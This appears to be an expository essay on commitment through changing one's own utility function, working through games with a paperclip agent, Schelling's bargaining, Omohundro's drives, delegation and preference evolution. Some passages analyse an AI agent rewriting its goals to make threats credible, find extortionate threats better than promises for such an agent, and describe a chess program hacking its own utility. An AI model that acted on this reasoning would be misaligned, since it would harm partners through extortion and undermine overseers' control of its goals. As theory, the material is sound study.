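# Commitment by changing or merging utility functions, and what threats do to it

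## Why an agent with a fixed goal has trouble making promises

A commitment binds an agent's later choices and so changes what others do now. People commit themselves with contracts, deposits and public vows. A software agent may also be able to commit itself by rewriting its own goal, in plain view of the others, so that it wants what it has promised. The standard example is an agent that wants only paperclips. Can such an agent, A, commit itself to a partner, B, which might want only thumbtacks? And does the commitment survive a threat from a third party, C, that is stronger than either?

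Two lines of theory seem to disagree about whether A would bind itself. Economists have argued since the 1950s that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, which suggests that A should be glad to do so. Theorists of artificial intelligence have argued that an agent with a goal will guard that goal against change, which suggests that A will refuse. Each argument holds under its own assumptions, so what A would do depends largely on which assumptions fit its situation.

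### Goals, promises and threats

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. The average matters because the agent rarely knows what its actions will bring about. It multiplies the number for each outcome $x$ by the probability of that outcome given an action $a$, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_x p(x \mid a)\,u(x)$$

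This sum is the expected utility of the action. A has a simple fixed goal, meaning its utility function counts only one thing, in this case paperclips. It would therefore choose a coin flip between 100 paperclips and none (expected utility 50) over a guaranteed 40.

*AGI-08 Talk*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), gives the usual reason to expect a capable agent to follow the rule. An agent that departs from it wastes resources by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, paying for every leg and never ending up better off, and anyone who notices can make money from it. An agent that can inspect and repair itself would have reason to remove such flaws. The argument applies even if the agent's goal isn't sensible.

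An agent makes a promise when it says it will benefit another party that complies, and a threat when it says it will harm one that does not. Either is credible if, when the time comes, the agent will want to carry it out or will be unable to avoid doing so. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) distinguishes threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, since he would probably rather not shoot, and the trespasser has to decide whether to believe him.

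### The game with Alice

A two-period game from work on AI agents that alter their own goals shows the difficulty precisely. Before the game, the agent promises to reward Alice if she plays Nice, or threatens to punish her if she plays Mean. Alice chooses in the first period, and the agent does better if she plays Nice. The agent acts in the second period. As an illustration, suppose the agent gives up 3 paperclips to provide a reward worth 5 to Alice, or 1 paperclip to impose a punishment that lowers her payoff by 4.

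| Alice plays | The agent then | Paperclips for the agent | Payoff to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | gives the reward | 7 | 5 |
| Nice | keeps the reward | 10 | 0 |
| Mean | punishes her | 3 | −2 |
| Mean | does nothing | 4 | 2 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by working backward from the last move. If Alice plays Nice, the agent can have 7 paperclips or 10, so it takes the 10. If she plays Mean, it can have 3 or 4, so it leaves her alone and gets 4. Alice can work this out before she moves. She expects 0 from Nice and 2 from Mean, so she plays Mean, and the agent ends up with 4 paperclips.

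Both parties would have preferred the outcome in which she plays Nice and collects her reward, which gives them 7 and 5 instead of 4 and 2. They don't reach it, even though the agent did not lie about the facts and may have meant its promise when it made it, because its utility function gives no weight to promises. Two futures with the same number of paperclips get the same score, whether or not the agent kept its word.

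Changing the numbers does not help much. Suppose the agent gives up $c$ paperclips to reward Alice and gains $g$ paperclips (6 in this example) if she plays Nice. The promise is worth making if $c < g$ and the reward more than covers what Alice gives up by playing Nice. But the agent does better by breaking it whenever $c > 0$. Any promise or threat therefore fails in the last period if the agent would lose something by carrying it out.

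The agent's inability to commit to the promise is more regrettable than its inability to commit to the threat, because commitment would help it cooperate in the first case and extort in the second. If the agent could bind itself to the promise, both it and Alice would gain. If it could bind itself to the threat, Alice would play Nice to avoid −2. The agent would then get its full 10 paperclips without punishing her, and she would get 0 instead of 2.

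Repeated dealings can make some promises credible. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, works through a case with two rounds. In the first, each of two players is friendly or aggressive. Each gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does. If the second round repeats the same game, the promise "I will be friendly tomorrow if you are friendly today" is not credible, because neither player has a reason to be friendly in the final round.

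The second round could be a different game, in which each player does best by matching the other. If both are friendly, each gets 50, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. The players can then agree to be friendly in the second round if both were friendly in the first, and aggressive otherwise. Cheating in the first round gains a player 20 immediately but loses them 30 in the second, so the promise holds as long as each player values second-round payoffs at more than two-thirds of first-round ones.

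Reputation works because a cheat would lose future cooperation, and because the injured partner can punish the cheat without acting against its own interest. An agent has no such future at stake if it could take everything by cheating once, or if it expects to grow too strong for its partner to punish. Alliances between powerful agents look like these cases, so reputation alone seems a weak foundation for them.

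### Gaining by losing options

If an agent will face no later consequences for breaking its word, it needs a way to impose a penalty on itself in advance. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with a house buyer. The house is worth \$20,000 to him, and the seller knows it, but he would like to pay only \$16,000. If he simply says that he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he forfeits \$5,000 if he pays more than \$16,000. He would now lose at least \$1,000 by buying at any higher price, so he really would walk away, and a seller who would rather accept \$16,000 than lose the sale has to take it.

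The size of the bet matters, because with only \$3,000 at stake the buyer would still pay up to \$17,000, and the seller could hold out for that price.

The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He later called such a step a strategic move, meaning one that influences another person's choice in the mover's favour by changing what that person expects the mover to do. In his analysis, a commitment, a threat and a promise can usually all take the same mathematical form, in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of his own payoffs.

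He gives a small example in which nothing else happens. Column chooses first, between I and II, and Row answers with i or ii.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row answers i | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| Row answers ii | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

If Row leaves its payoffs unchanged, Column plays I, Row answers i, and Row gets 2. Suppose instead that Row subtracts 5 from both of its payoffs for i before Column moves, and Column sees this. Row will now answer ii whatever Column plays, so Column does best with II, and Row gets 5. Row gains 3 even though it only lowered its own payoffs.

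There are other ways to make a commitment credible. A driver who is going too fast to stop can no longer give way. A creditor who hands his claims to a collection agency leaves the decision to someone with different incentives, which economists call strategic delegation. For a threat to work, the target has to believe it will be carried out. The threat need not harm the target more than the one who makes it, though some of Schelling's contemporaries thought it must.

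If withholding Alice's reward carried a penalty worth more than 3 paperclips, the agent would prefer to give it to her, she would know it, and she would play Nice. Similarly, if failing to punish her carried a penalty worth more than 1 paperclip, the agent would prefer to carry out its threat, and she would know that too. Schelling notes that corporations have long valued the legal "right" to be sued because nobody lends to a borrower whom no court can force to repay.

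Outside penalties can be bargained away, though. The seller of the house can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, adding that he will otherwise sell at \$16,000, in which case the third person collects nothing. Using courts raises the same problem again, because, as Myerson points out, one then has to ask what commits the officials to punishing those who break contracts and sparing those who keep them. This question matters for agents as strong as any court. An agent that can edit its own program seems to have a neater solution, which is to write the penalty into its utility function.

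### Why an agent normally guards its goal

The standard view in AI theory is that A will not change its utility function. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including protecting their own utility functions, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. When A considers caring about thumbtacks instead of paperclips, it can judge the proposal only by how many paperclips would result. A successor that cares about thumbtacks would make thumbtacks instead of paperclips, so A rejects the change.

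Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this into a theorem and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, the agent acts on the world at each step $t$ and selects the utility function it will have at the next step. The environment then sends back a percept, their word for whatever the agent observes. They compare three kinds of agent.

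A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to install a function that gives every outcome the maximum score, after which it has nothing left to achieve. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function but fails to see that a modified successor will behave differently, so it is indifferent to whether it changes itself and may damage itself by accident.

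The *realistic* agent avoids both mistakes. In slightly simplified notation, it values an action $a_t$ after a history $h$ as

$$Q_t(h, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\right]$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the environment responds, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later utility. The last term is the value of letting the successor's policy $\pi_{t+1}$ take over. The agent scores everything, including its successor's behaviour, with its current utility function $u_t$. A realistic chess program therefore leaves the bug alone, because a successor whose utility function is satisfied by any position would win fewer games.

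For agents of this last kind, Everitt and colleagues prove that every successor the agent installs will still act optimally by the first utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown only that an optimal agent of this kind *can* leave itself unmodified. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster.

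Suppose an agent considers installing a successor that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some percept. The proof compares this with taking the same action in the world but keeping the old policy. Each percept has the same probability in both cases. The successor does no better than the old policy after any percept and strictly worse after at least one, so its expected score is lower and an optimal agent will not install it.

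The argument depends on the claim "equally likely in the two cases". Everitt and colleagues justify it by assuming modification independence, which means that neither the agent's utility functions nor its beliefs about what the environment will send back depend on how it has modified itself. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are sealed off from the world. The assumption is hard to object to for an agent alone with a chessboard.

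The theorem still holds, but it does not cover the agent's dealings with Alice. Her move is a percept for the agent, and if she can look inside the agent before she chooses, the probability that she plays Nice depends on the goal she finds there. If she finds the original paperclip goal, she plays Mean and the agent gets 4 paperclips. If she finds a goal that also penalises broken promises, she plays Nice and the agent is left with 7 after paying her. The agent still judges the new goal by the old one, as Omohundro said it would, but here the old goal favours the change. Hibbard quotes a more cautious formulation by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose self-rewriting "Gödel machine" may alter its utility function only after proving that the change is useful by its present one. The change in this example could meet that condition.

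Omohundro himself lists three cases in which an agent might do well to change its utility function, all of which arise because the function is physically stored in the world. The first is a function that refers to its own stored value, which he thinks nobody is likely to want to build. The second is a function so large that the agent saves resources by deleting parts it expects never to use. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, concerns games against other agents. An agent can add a term that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent too, and then reveal the term to a possible attacker. This makes the threat to retaliate credible, so the attacker may stay away.

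Omohundro called these "odd cases" and did not discuss them further. The third seems odd only for an agent that seldom deals with others of comparable strength, and it is not limited to threats. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) includes criminal systems that accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to stay out of prison, which amounts to a promise of good behaviour. A paperclip agent should, by the standard of its original utility function, accept such a term whenever it expects to make more paperclips free and law-abiding than in prison with that function unchanged.

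## How changing one's own goal makes promises and threats believable

A law-abiding term in its utility function can earn a paperclip agent more paperclips because others treat it differently once they know the term is there. The same reasoning covers promises and threats in general. Call the agent's original function $U$ and the one it adopts $V$. In the first stage the agent picks $V$, and the others see it and respond. In the second stage the agent does whatever $V$ ranks highest. But the agent made its choice in the first stage by the standard of $U$, so the problem it solved there was

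$$\max_V \; U\big(a_V(r(V)),\; r(V)\big)$$

where $r(V)$ is how the others respond to seeing $V$, and $a_V(r)$ is the action that $V$ ranks highest given that response. Keeping the old goal is one of the options ($V = U$), so the agent changes only if some other function does better.

An agent can gain by swapping its utility function $U$ for $V$ only if the swap changes how others act. If they would act the same way whatever function they saw, the swap could only lower the agent's score, since an agent with $U$ already takes the best action by $U$. In the game with Alice, her response is worth 6 paperclips to the agent, which gives up 3 to pay her.

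### When an agent would want to change, and why pretending is not enough

Alice comes from work on self-altering AI agents that lists three conditions under which an agent would change its utility function. The agent must expect the change to lead to better results as judged by its old function. It must care how other agents will treat it. And others must be able to observe its utility function, at least in part. Strictly, the first condition alone determines whether the agent would change, but it will rarely hold unless the other two do. An agent that quickly became the most powerful thing in its surroundings would not care how others treated it, so it would probably keep its goal.

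An agent can appear to change its goal without doing so. Suppose an agent wants paperclips if some mathematical conjecture is true and thumbtacks if it is false. If it is making thumbtacks and then finds a proof of the conjecture, it will switch to paperclips, but its utility function will be the same as before.

The first condition can look contradictory. Let $\pi$ be the best behaviour by $U$ and $\pi'$ the best behaviour by $V$. If adopting $V$ leads to more paperclips, then $\pi'$ apparently scores higher on $U$ than $\pi$, which was supposed to score highest. Why doesn't the agent just keep $U$ and follow $\pi'$?

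Others may respond to an agent's utility function itself, not only to its behaviour. Suppose a villain has a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. Unless the agent adopts $V$, he will shoot it and then destroy everything of value under $U$. Acting as though it had $V$ won't help, because the scanner would still detect $U$. The best behaviour, judged by $U$, therefore includes replacing $U$, which resolves the contradiction.

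Alice is a less extreme case than the villain. She cares about the agent's utility function only because she can use it to predict whether she will get her reward. An agent that kept $U$ and was still certain to give her the reward would suit her equally well. But once she has played Nice, keeping the 3 paperclips scores higher under $U$ than handing them over.

Some decision theorists would dispute that last step. Under functional decision theory, a rival to the standard account, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in other people's predictions of it. If Alice could accurately predict an agent that followed this theory, the agent would pay her without any change of goal. So perhaps only agents that follow the standard account need to change their goals to keep promises like this one. But the theory doesn't help in the same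 way with the villain, because he demands a change to the agent's utility function rather than its behaviour.

### The game with Alice, solved again

Before Alice moves, the agent can add one of two terms to its utility function. The first subtracts a penalty $k$ if the agent breaks its promise to reward her. The second, a taste for revenge, adds $\rho$ for every unit of harm the agent does to her after she has played Mean. In the same illustrative example as before, punishing her lowers her payoff by 4, so the revenge term adds $4\rho$.

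| Alice plays | The agent then | Paperclips ($U$) | $V$ with a penalty | $V$ with revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | gives the reward | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Nice | keeps the reward | 10 | $10 - k$ | 10 |
| Mean | punishes her | 3 | 3 | $3 + 4\rho$ |
| Mean | does nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

As before, any penalty above 3 makes the promise credible and leaves the agent with 7 paperclips. The agent could keep more by promising a smaller reward. If a smaller reward takes proportionally fewer paperclips, the agent can give up 1.5 paperclips to provide a reward worth 2.5 to Alice. That is still more than the 2 she gets from Mean, so she still plays Nice, and the agent keeps 8.5. The penalty now only has to exceed 1.5. In general, the penalty only has to exceed what the agent gives up by keeping its promise, and the reward only has to be worth slightly more to Alice than her alternative, which here takes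 about 1.2 paperclips.

A huge penalty, even one the agent never incurs, is harmless only if the agent knows in advance how many paperclips keeping its promise will take. Suppose the original reward takes 3 paperclips nine times in ten and 9 otherwise, and the agent learns which only after Alice has moved. With a penalty of 5, the agent gives the reward when it takes 3 paperclips and reneges when it takes 9. Alice expects 4.5, so she still plays Nice, and the agent averages 7.3 paperclips. With a penalty of 100, the agent always gives the reward and averages 6.4. The agent reneges when keeping the promise would take more paperclips than the penalty, so by its original goal it would like the penalty to be high enough to convince Alice but no higher.

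Revenge requires a smaller change to the agent's goal. A vengeful agent punishes if $3 + 4\rho > 4$, that is, if $\rho$ is more than a quarter of a paperclip per unit of harm. Alice then plays Nice to avoid the punishment, and the agent gets all 10 paperclips without ever punishing her.

By the original goal, then, the threat is better than the promise. A promise requires the agent to give up some paperclips when it works, whereas a threat does so only when it fails. Let $q$ be the chance that Alice misses or disbelieves the change and plays Mean anyway. The promise is worth $7 - 3q$ paperclips on average and the threat $10 - 7q$, so the threat is better whenever $q$ is below 3/4. The mechanism itself does not steer a paperclip agent towards the promise, which is the version that benefits its partner.

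The human taste for vengeance involves the same trade-off. Friedman and Singh (2008) modelled it as a part of utility that depends on a person's emotional state, and asked how it could survive when acting on it generally lowers a person's material payoff. In one of their long-run equilibria, vengeful and non-vengeful people coexist and both gain.

The power to rewrite one's goal also weakens reputation. An agent that has cheated Alice in public can add a penalty term afterwards and win new partners. It therefore loses less by cheating, and partners who realise this will trust its past behaviour less. They may insist on seeing the penalty term before they deal with the agent.

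### Would a selfish person want a conscience?

The economist Frank (1987) had already asked this kind of question about people. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* asks whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. In his example, a blush can embarrass someone at the time by giving away a lie, but a person known to blush has a great advantage wherever others need to trust them. His model does not take tastes as given, and the tastes that emerge are those that help people bind themselves to actions they will later find unattractive.

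Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells one of Frank's cases, in which two friends consider starting a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the accounts, and each could easily cheat the other. Schelling had discussed a harder case of the same kind, in which a kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears she will go to the police. He suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could expose the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess, and Frank's answer is that emotions can make the promise believable instead. As Collins (2012) summarises the later book in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt keeps people to their promises when they would gain by cheating, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they gain nothing by it. Guilt corresponds to the penalty in the Alice game, and anger to the taste for revenge.

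Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, show how such tastes alter the outcome in two simple games. In their trust game, one player can keep 3 euros or hand them to a trustee. If handed over, the money doubles, and the trustee chooses to send back 0, 2, 4 or 6 euros. A selfish trustee would send back nothing, so the first player keeps the 3 euros and the trustee gets nothing. If the trustee is committed to returning 4, the first player hands the money over and gets 4 euros instead of 3, and the trustee gets 2 instead of 0. For the trustee to return 4 rather than keep all 6, the guilt of keeping everything has to outweigh the extra 4 euros.

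The other is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a split of 4 euros in whole euros, and if the responder rejects it neither gets anything. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount and so gets at most 1 euro. Now give the responder a dislike of being behind, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. When the responder receives $x$ and the proposer a larger amount $y$, the responder's utility is

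$$x - \alpha\,(y - x)$$

An offer of 1 leaves 3 for the proposer and gives the responder $1 - 2\alpha$, which is worse than nothing if $\alpha$ is above one half. The proposer's best offer is then 2. Here the commitment only moves a euro or two from one player to the other, and Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that some commitments leave the group as a whole worse off.

They also distinguish two ways commitment can help the committed person: by changing how an existing partner behaves, or by getting that person chosen as a partner. The second works only for some preferences. A player with money to entrust will look for a trustee who feels guilty about keeping it, but a proposer would rather face a responder who seldom rejects offers. The same should hold for Alice. If she could walk away and get 1 elsewhere, she would avoid the vengeful agent, which offers her only 0 or −2, and stay with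 the agent that reliably gives her 5. So the advantage of threats over promises in the original game depends partly on Alice being unable to walk away.

A conscience helps its owner only if others can recognise it. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, imagines every dishonest person born with a letter D on the forehead. Dishonest people could then deal only with each other, so they would do badly and eventually disappear. In practice, checking someone's character takes effort, so honest people don't investigate everyone they deal with and some dishonest people survive.

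An example with invented payoffs shows how this balances out. Two honest partners get 4 each, and two cheats get 1 each. When an honest person meets a cheat, the cheat gets 6 and the honest person gets 0. An honest person can give up $d$ of their payoff to find an honest partner for certain. Let $h$ be the share of honest people in the population.

- Checking gives an honest person $4 - d$, and taking a chance on a random partner gives $4h$, so honest people check whenever $h < 1 - d/4$.
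- While they check, the cheats can only deal with each other. They earn 1, less than the honest as long as $d$ is below 3, and so the honest share grows.
- Once $h$ is above $1 - d/4$, nobody bothers to check. A cheat then earns $6h + (1 - h)$, more than an honest person's $4h$, and so the honest share shrinks.

The population settles where $h = 1 - d/4$. If checking costs 1, a quarter of the population are cheats, and if it costs 2, half are. If checking is free there are none, as with the letter D. Neither type can take over while checking has a cost, because people get careless when almost everyone is honest, and honest partners become worth searching for when almost everyone cheats.

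The weak point in this account is faking. Once people trust those who seem committed, someone who fakes commitment does better than both those who are committed and those who plainly aren't. Akdeniz and van Veelen grant this but set it aside, arguing that people do reject unfair offers and return money entrusted to them, so evolution must have found some way of making commitment work. Collins is less sure, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy and faking an emotion seems to take little effort. He suspects that cheats may get caught too often to benefit, in which case reputation explains much of what Frank attributes to emotion. For a software agent, the problem depends on whether others can read its code and trust what they find.

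### Managers with different goals from their owners

Although people can't choose their tastes at will, firms can choose what they pay their managers for. John Vickers used this in 1985 to study commitment through strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas followed in 1987. In their models, each firm's owner cares only about profit, which corresponds to $U$. The manager, who makes the daily decisions, cares about whatever the contract rewards, which corresponds to $V$. Rival managers know each other's contracts.

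The simplest case is a Cournot market, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Let the highest price anyone would pay, minus the unit cost, equal 1. If the firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the margin on each unit is $1 - q_1 - q_2$, and the profit of firm $i$ facing firm $j$ is

$$\pi_i = q_i\,(1 - q_i - q_j)$$

Fershtman and Judd let owners reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Giving revenue some weight has the same effect as paying a bonus of $\theta_i$ per unit sold on top of profit, so the manager maximises

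$$q_i\,(1 + \theta_i - q_i - q_j)$$

For a given output by the rival, the best choice is $q_i = (1 + \theta_i - q_j)/2$. The bonus makes the manager produce more, and the rival, who can see this coming, produces less. Solving the two equations together gives

$$q_i = \frac{1 + 2\theta_i - \theta_j}{3}, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{(1 - \theta_i - \theta_j)(1 + 2\theta_i - \theta_j)}{9}$$

Without bonuses each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If only firm 1 can offer a bonus, its profit is $(1 - \theta_1)(1 + 2\theta_1)/9$, which is highest at $\theta_1 = 1/4$. It then produces 1/2 and earns 1/8, while its rival cuts back to 1/4 and earns 1/16.

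If both owners can offer a bonus, each does best with $\theta_i = (1 - \theta_j)/4$, so both choose 1/5. Each firm produces 2/5 and earns 2/25.

| Who offers a bonus | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| Firm 1 only | 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.125 and 0.0625 |
| Both | 2/5 and 2/5 | 0.08 and 0.08 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma over which goals to give their managers. Compared with a market in which neither firm can commit, a firm that commits alone earns about 12 percent more, but when both commit, each earns 28 percent less. If firm 2 offers its bonus of 1/5 and firm 1 offers none, firm 1 earns only about 0.071, which is less than it earns when both commit.

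This case also shows why pretending isn't enough. A manager with the bonus really does want to produce 1/2. Suppose firm 1 instead keeps a manager who cares only about profit, but announces that it will produce 1/2. If the rival believed this and produced 1/4, the manager would do better to cut output to 3/8, which earns about 0.141 instead of 0.125. The rival can work this out, so it ignores the announcement.

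A Stackelberg leader is a firm that commits first and lets the other firm adjust. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, something similar can happen between two partners who each promise a level of effort and then choose how much to deliver. If one strongly dislikes breaking promises and the other hardly minds, the first acts as a leader and the second as a follower. If both dislike it moderately, they promise the maximum and then deliver slightly less. So when a promise concerns an amount, even a moderate penalty for breaking it may get most of that amount delivered.

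Fershtman and Judd consider why an owner would change the manager's goal when a fixed order would be simpler. If firm 1 orders its manager to produce exactly 1/3 whatever happens, firm 2 can't lower that output with a bonus, so its own best output is also 1/3. The firms then reach the ordinary outcome, and both are better off than in the contest over bonuses. But this works only if the owners know the market in advance. If demand is uncertain, they want managers who can react to it, and a manager who reacts to the market will also react to the rival's incentives. Similarly, an agent that commits by changing its goal keeps its flexibility, which leaves it open to other agents' commitments.

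The direction of the change depends on how the firms compete. When they sell different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners penalise sales instead of rewarding them. A manager who is reluctant to sell sets a high price, and the rival responds by raising its own. Suppose each firm sells $1 - m_i + m_j/2$ units, where $m_i$ is its markup over cost. Without a penalty, each earns about 0.444. When both owners choose the best penalty, 1/11 per unit sold, each earns about 0.463. Sklivas also finds that changing managers' incentives moves quantity competition towards the perfectly competitive outcome and price competition towards the collusive one. Whether mutual commitment helps or hurts those who commit therefore depends on how each responds to the other.

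The contrast may partly reflect the limited contracts in these models. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that if owners have enough control over managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether firms compete on price or quantity. In the paper's linear case, owners reward managers for a combination of their own firm's profit and the rival's. An agent that can write any utility function has at least that much freedom, so the two-term contracts of the 1980s may not predict well what it would choose.

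Fershtman and Judd also find that the distortion depends on the number of competitors. A monopolist wants its manager to maximise profit, because it has no rival to influence. In the quantity game, the same becomes true as the number of firms grows very large. This fits the second condition for changing a goal, that an agent must care about others' responses, but adds that having many rivals can also remove the incentive.

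### Preferences that ignore some differences

A bonus for sales can make a manager prefer an outcome that is worse for the owner. A smaller change is to stop distinguishing between some outcomes. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies players who group neighbouring payoffs and treat those in the same group as equal. Such a player may be indifferent between a better outcome and a worse one but never prefers the worse. For example, a car buyer might try to regard \$20,000 as just as bad as \$22,000, and both as worse than \$16,000, in the hope of getting an offer near \$16,000.

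As in the delegation models, players first choose how to bundle their payoffs, see each other's choice, and then play the game. Each choice of bundling is judged by the original payoffs it leads to. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 11 while the other gets 0. If both players bundle payoffs of 10 or more, treating them as equally good, neither has a reason to defect for the extra point, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

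A player also wouldn't gain by going back to finer preferences. If one player does so and then defects, the other faces a payoff of 0. The other player is satisfied with 10 but not with 0, and so defects too.

In the Cournot market, a single firm can treat all its payoffs as equally good, which leaves it no reason to move away from an output of 1/2. The rival then produces 1/4, and the committed firm earns 1/8, as with the best sales bonus. When both firms commit, the results differ sharply from those of delegation. If each treats all profits of 1/8 or more as equally good, they can each produce 1/4 and share the monopoly profit, earning 1/8 each. A firm that distinguished among these profits would raise its output to 3/8 and earn 0.141, but a firm that treats them as equal gains nothing by doing so.

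| How the firms commit | Profit when one commits | Profit for each when both commit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales bonus | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Coarse preferences | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Halpern and colleagues trace the difference to two restrictions on the new preferences. Coarse preferences never reverse the original ranking, so a player who moves to improve its coarse payoff also improves its real one. And a coarse player is indifferent over a range of actions, so it can treat its rival better than its own interest requires. By contrast, a manager with a sales bonus has only one best output, which is aggressive. They also show that these results hold only if others are likely enough to notice a change of preferences.

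Indifference commits a player less firmly than a penalty does, though. Every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium after the players coarsen their preferences, so coarsening makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Two players who are content with 10 can still both defect and get 1 each.

This may be enough for Alice. Suppose the paperclip agent treats 7 paperclips and anything above 7 as equally good. Once she has played Nice, it no longer cares whether it pays her. If it flips a coin to decide, she expects 2.5 from Nice, which still beats the 2 she gets from Mean, and the agent averages 8.5 paperclips. If it breaks ties in favour of keeping paperclips, she would get nothing from Nice, so she plays Mean, as she did before the change. She does better with Nice only if the chance of payment is above 40 percent, and she can't know whether it is from the coarse utility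 function alone.

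## Whether others can see the change and trust it to last

If the agent has a coarse utility function, Alice doesn't know how it will break ties. A penalty or a taste for revenge would make the agent easier to predict, but only if she can see it and expects the agent to still have it when it responds to her. If she can't see it, a penalty doesn't help the agent, and a taste for revenge makes the agent worse off, because she plays Mean anyway and the agent then gives up a paperclip to punish her.

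### Which preferences pay when others can see them

Economists have mostly studied this question in evolving populations rather than in agents that edit themselves. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many descendants or imitators they have. The preferences correspond to $V$ and the material payoffs to $U$. Nobody chooses $V$, but a type whose $V$ leads to higher $U$ becomes more common, so the results are a guide to which goals would be worth adopting.

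Early work in this tradition considered a few preferences at a time and assumed that everyone could see them. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) allows every possible preference and lets each player see the other's preferences with probability $p$. A player who doesn't see the other's preferences knows only how common each type is in the population. Tu and Juang's *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the model to players with different roles, such as buyers and sellers.

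The payoffs from the earlier example of honest people and cheats form a prisoner's dilemma that can illustrate the results. Two cooperators get 4 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose first that everyone is selfish and can see everyone else's preferences ($p = 1$). They all defect and earn 1. A few newcomers then arrive who cooperate when they recognise each other and otherwise defect. They earn 1 against the selfish players and 4 against each other. If they make up 1 percent of the population, they average 1.03 while the selfish players still earn 1, so the newcomers spread. Game theorists call this a secret handshake. It works against any outcome that both players could improve on, which is why Dekel and colleagues found that only efficient outcomes are stable when preferences are visible. An outcome is efficient,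 in their sense, if no other strategy would earn the players more when both use it.

If nobody can see anyone's preferences ($p = 0$), the newcomers can't recognise each other. If everyone cooperated, a selfish newcomer would earn 6 undetected, compared with the cooperators' 4. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, here mutual defection, where neither player could earn more by changing only their own action.

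One might expect something in between when players sometimes see each other's preferences. Let the newcomers cooperate only when they see that they are facing another newcomer. When two of them meet, each earns on average

$$4p^2 + 6p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 4p - p^2$$

which is more than 1 for any positive $p$. Even if players see each other's preferences only one time in ten, two newcomers average 1.39. Tu and Juang give an example of the same kind, in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive chance of observation, although it is the only equilibrium of the material game.

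Mutual cooperation isn't stable either. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reports that in games like the prisoner's dilemma it fails whenever $p$ is below 1. To see the difficulty, suppose cooperators keep cooperating as long as they think the chance of defection is at most 5 percent. A newcomer can then defect 5 percent of the time, and even cooperators who know its type will keep cooperating with it. Its average payoff is 4.1, compared with their 4.

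Nobody can exploit cooperators who tolerate no risk of defection. But when they can't see a stranger's preferences, there is always some chance that he is a newcomer who defects, so they stop cooperating with strangers. Soon they can't rely on each other either, because a fellow cooperator may not have recognised them. With full observation, cooperators can see everyone's preferences, so zero tolerance works.

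| Chance of seeing the other's preferences | Is mutual defection stable? | Is mutual cooperation stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Between none and certainty | No | No |
| Certainty | No | Yes |

Stability is a demanding standard, though, because any gain to a newcomer, however small, counts against it. A newcomer that always defects earns 1 when the cooperators detect it and 6 when they don't. Its average is $6 - 5p$, which exceeds 4 only if the chance of detection, $p$, is below 0.4. A fairly modest chance of detection is therefore enough to keep out newcomers that always defect, and the remaining problem is persistent small defections.

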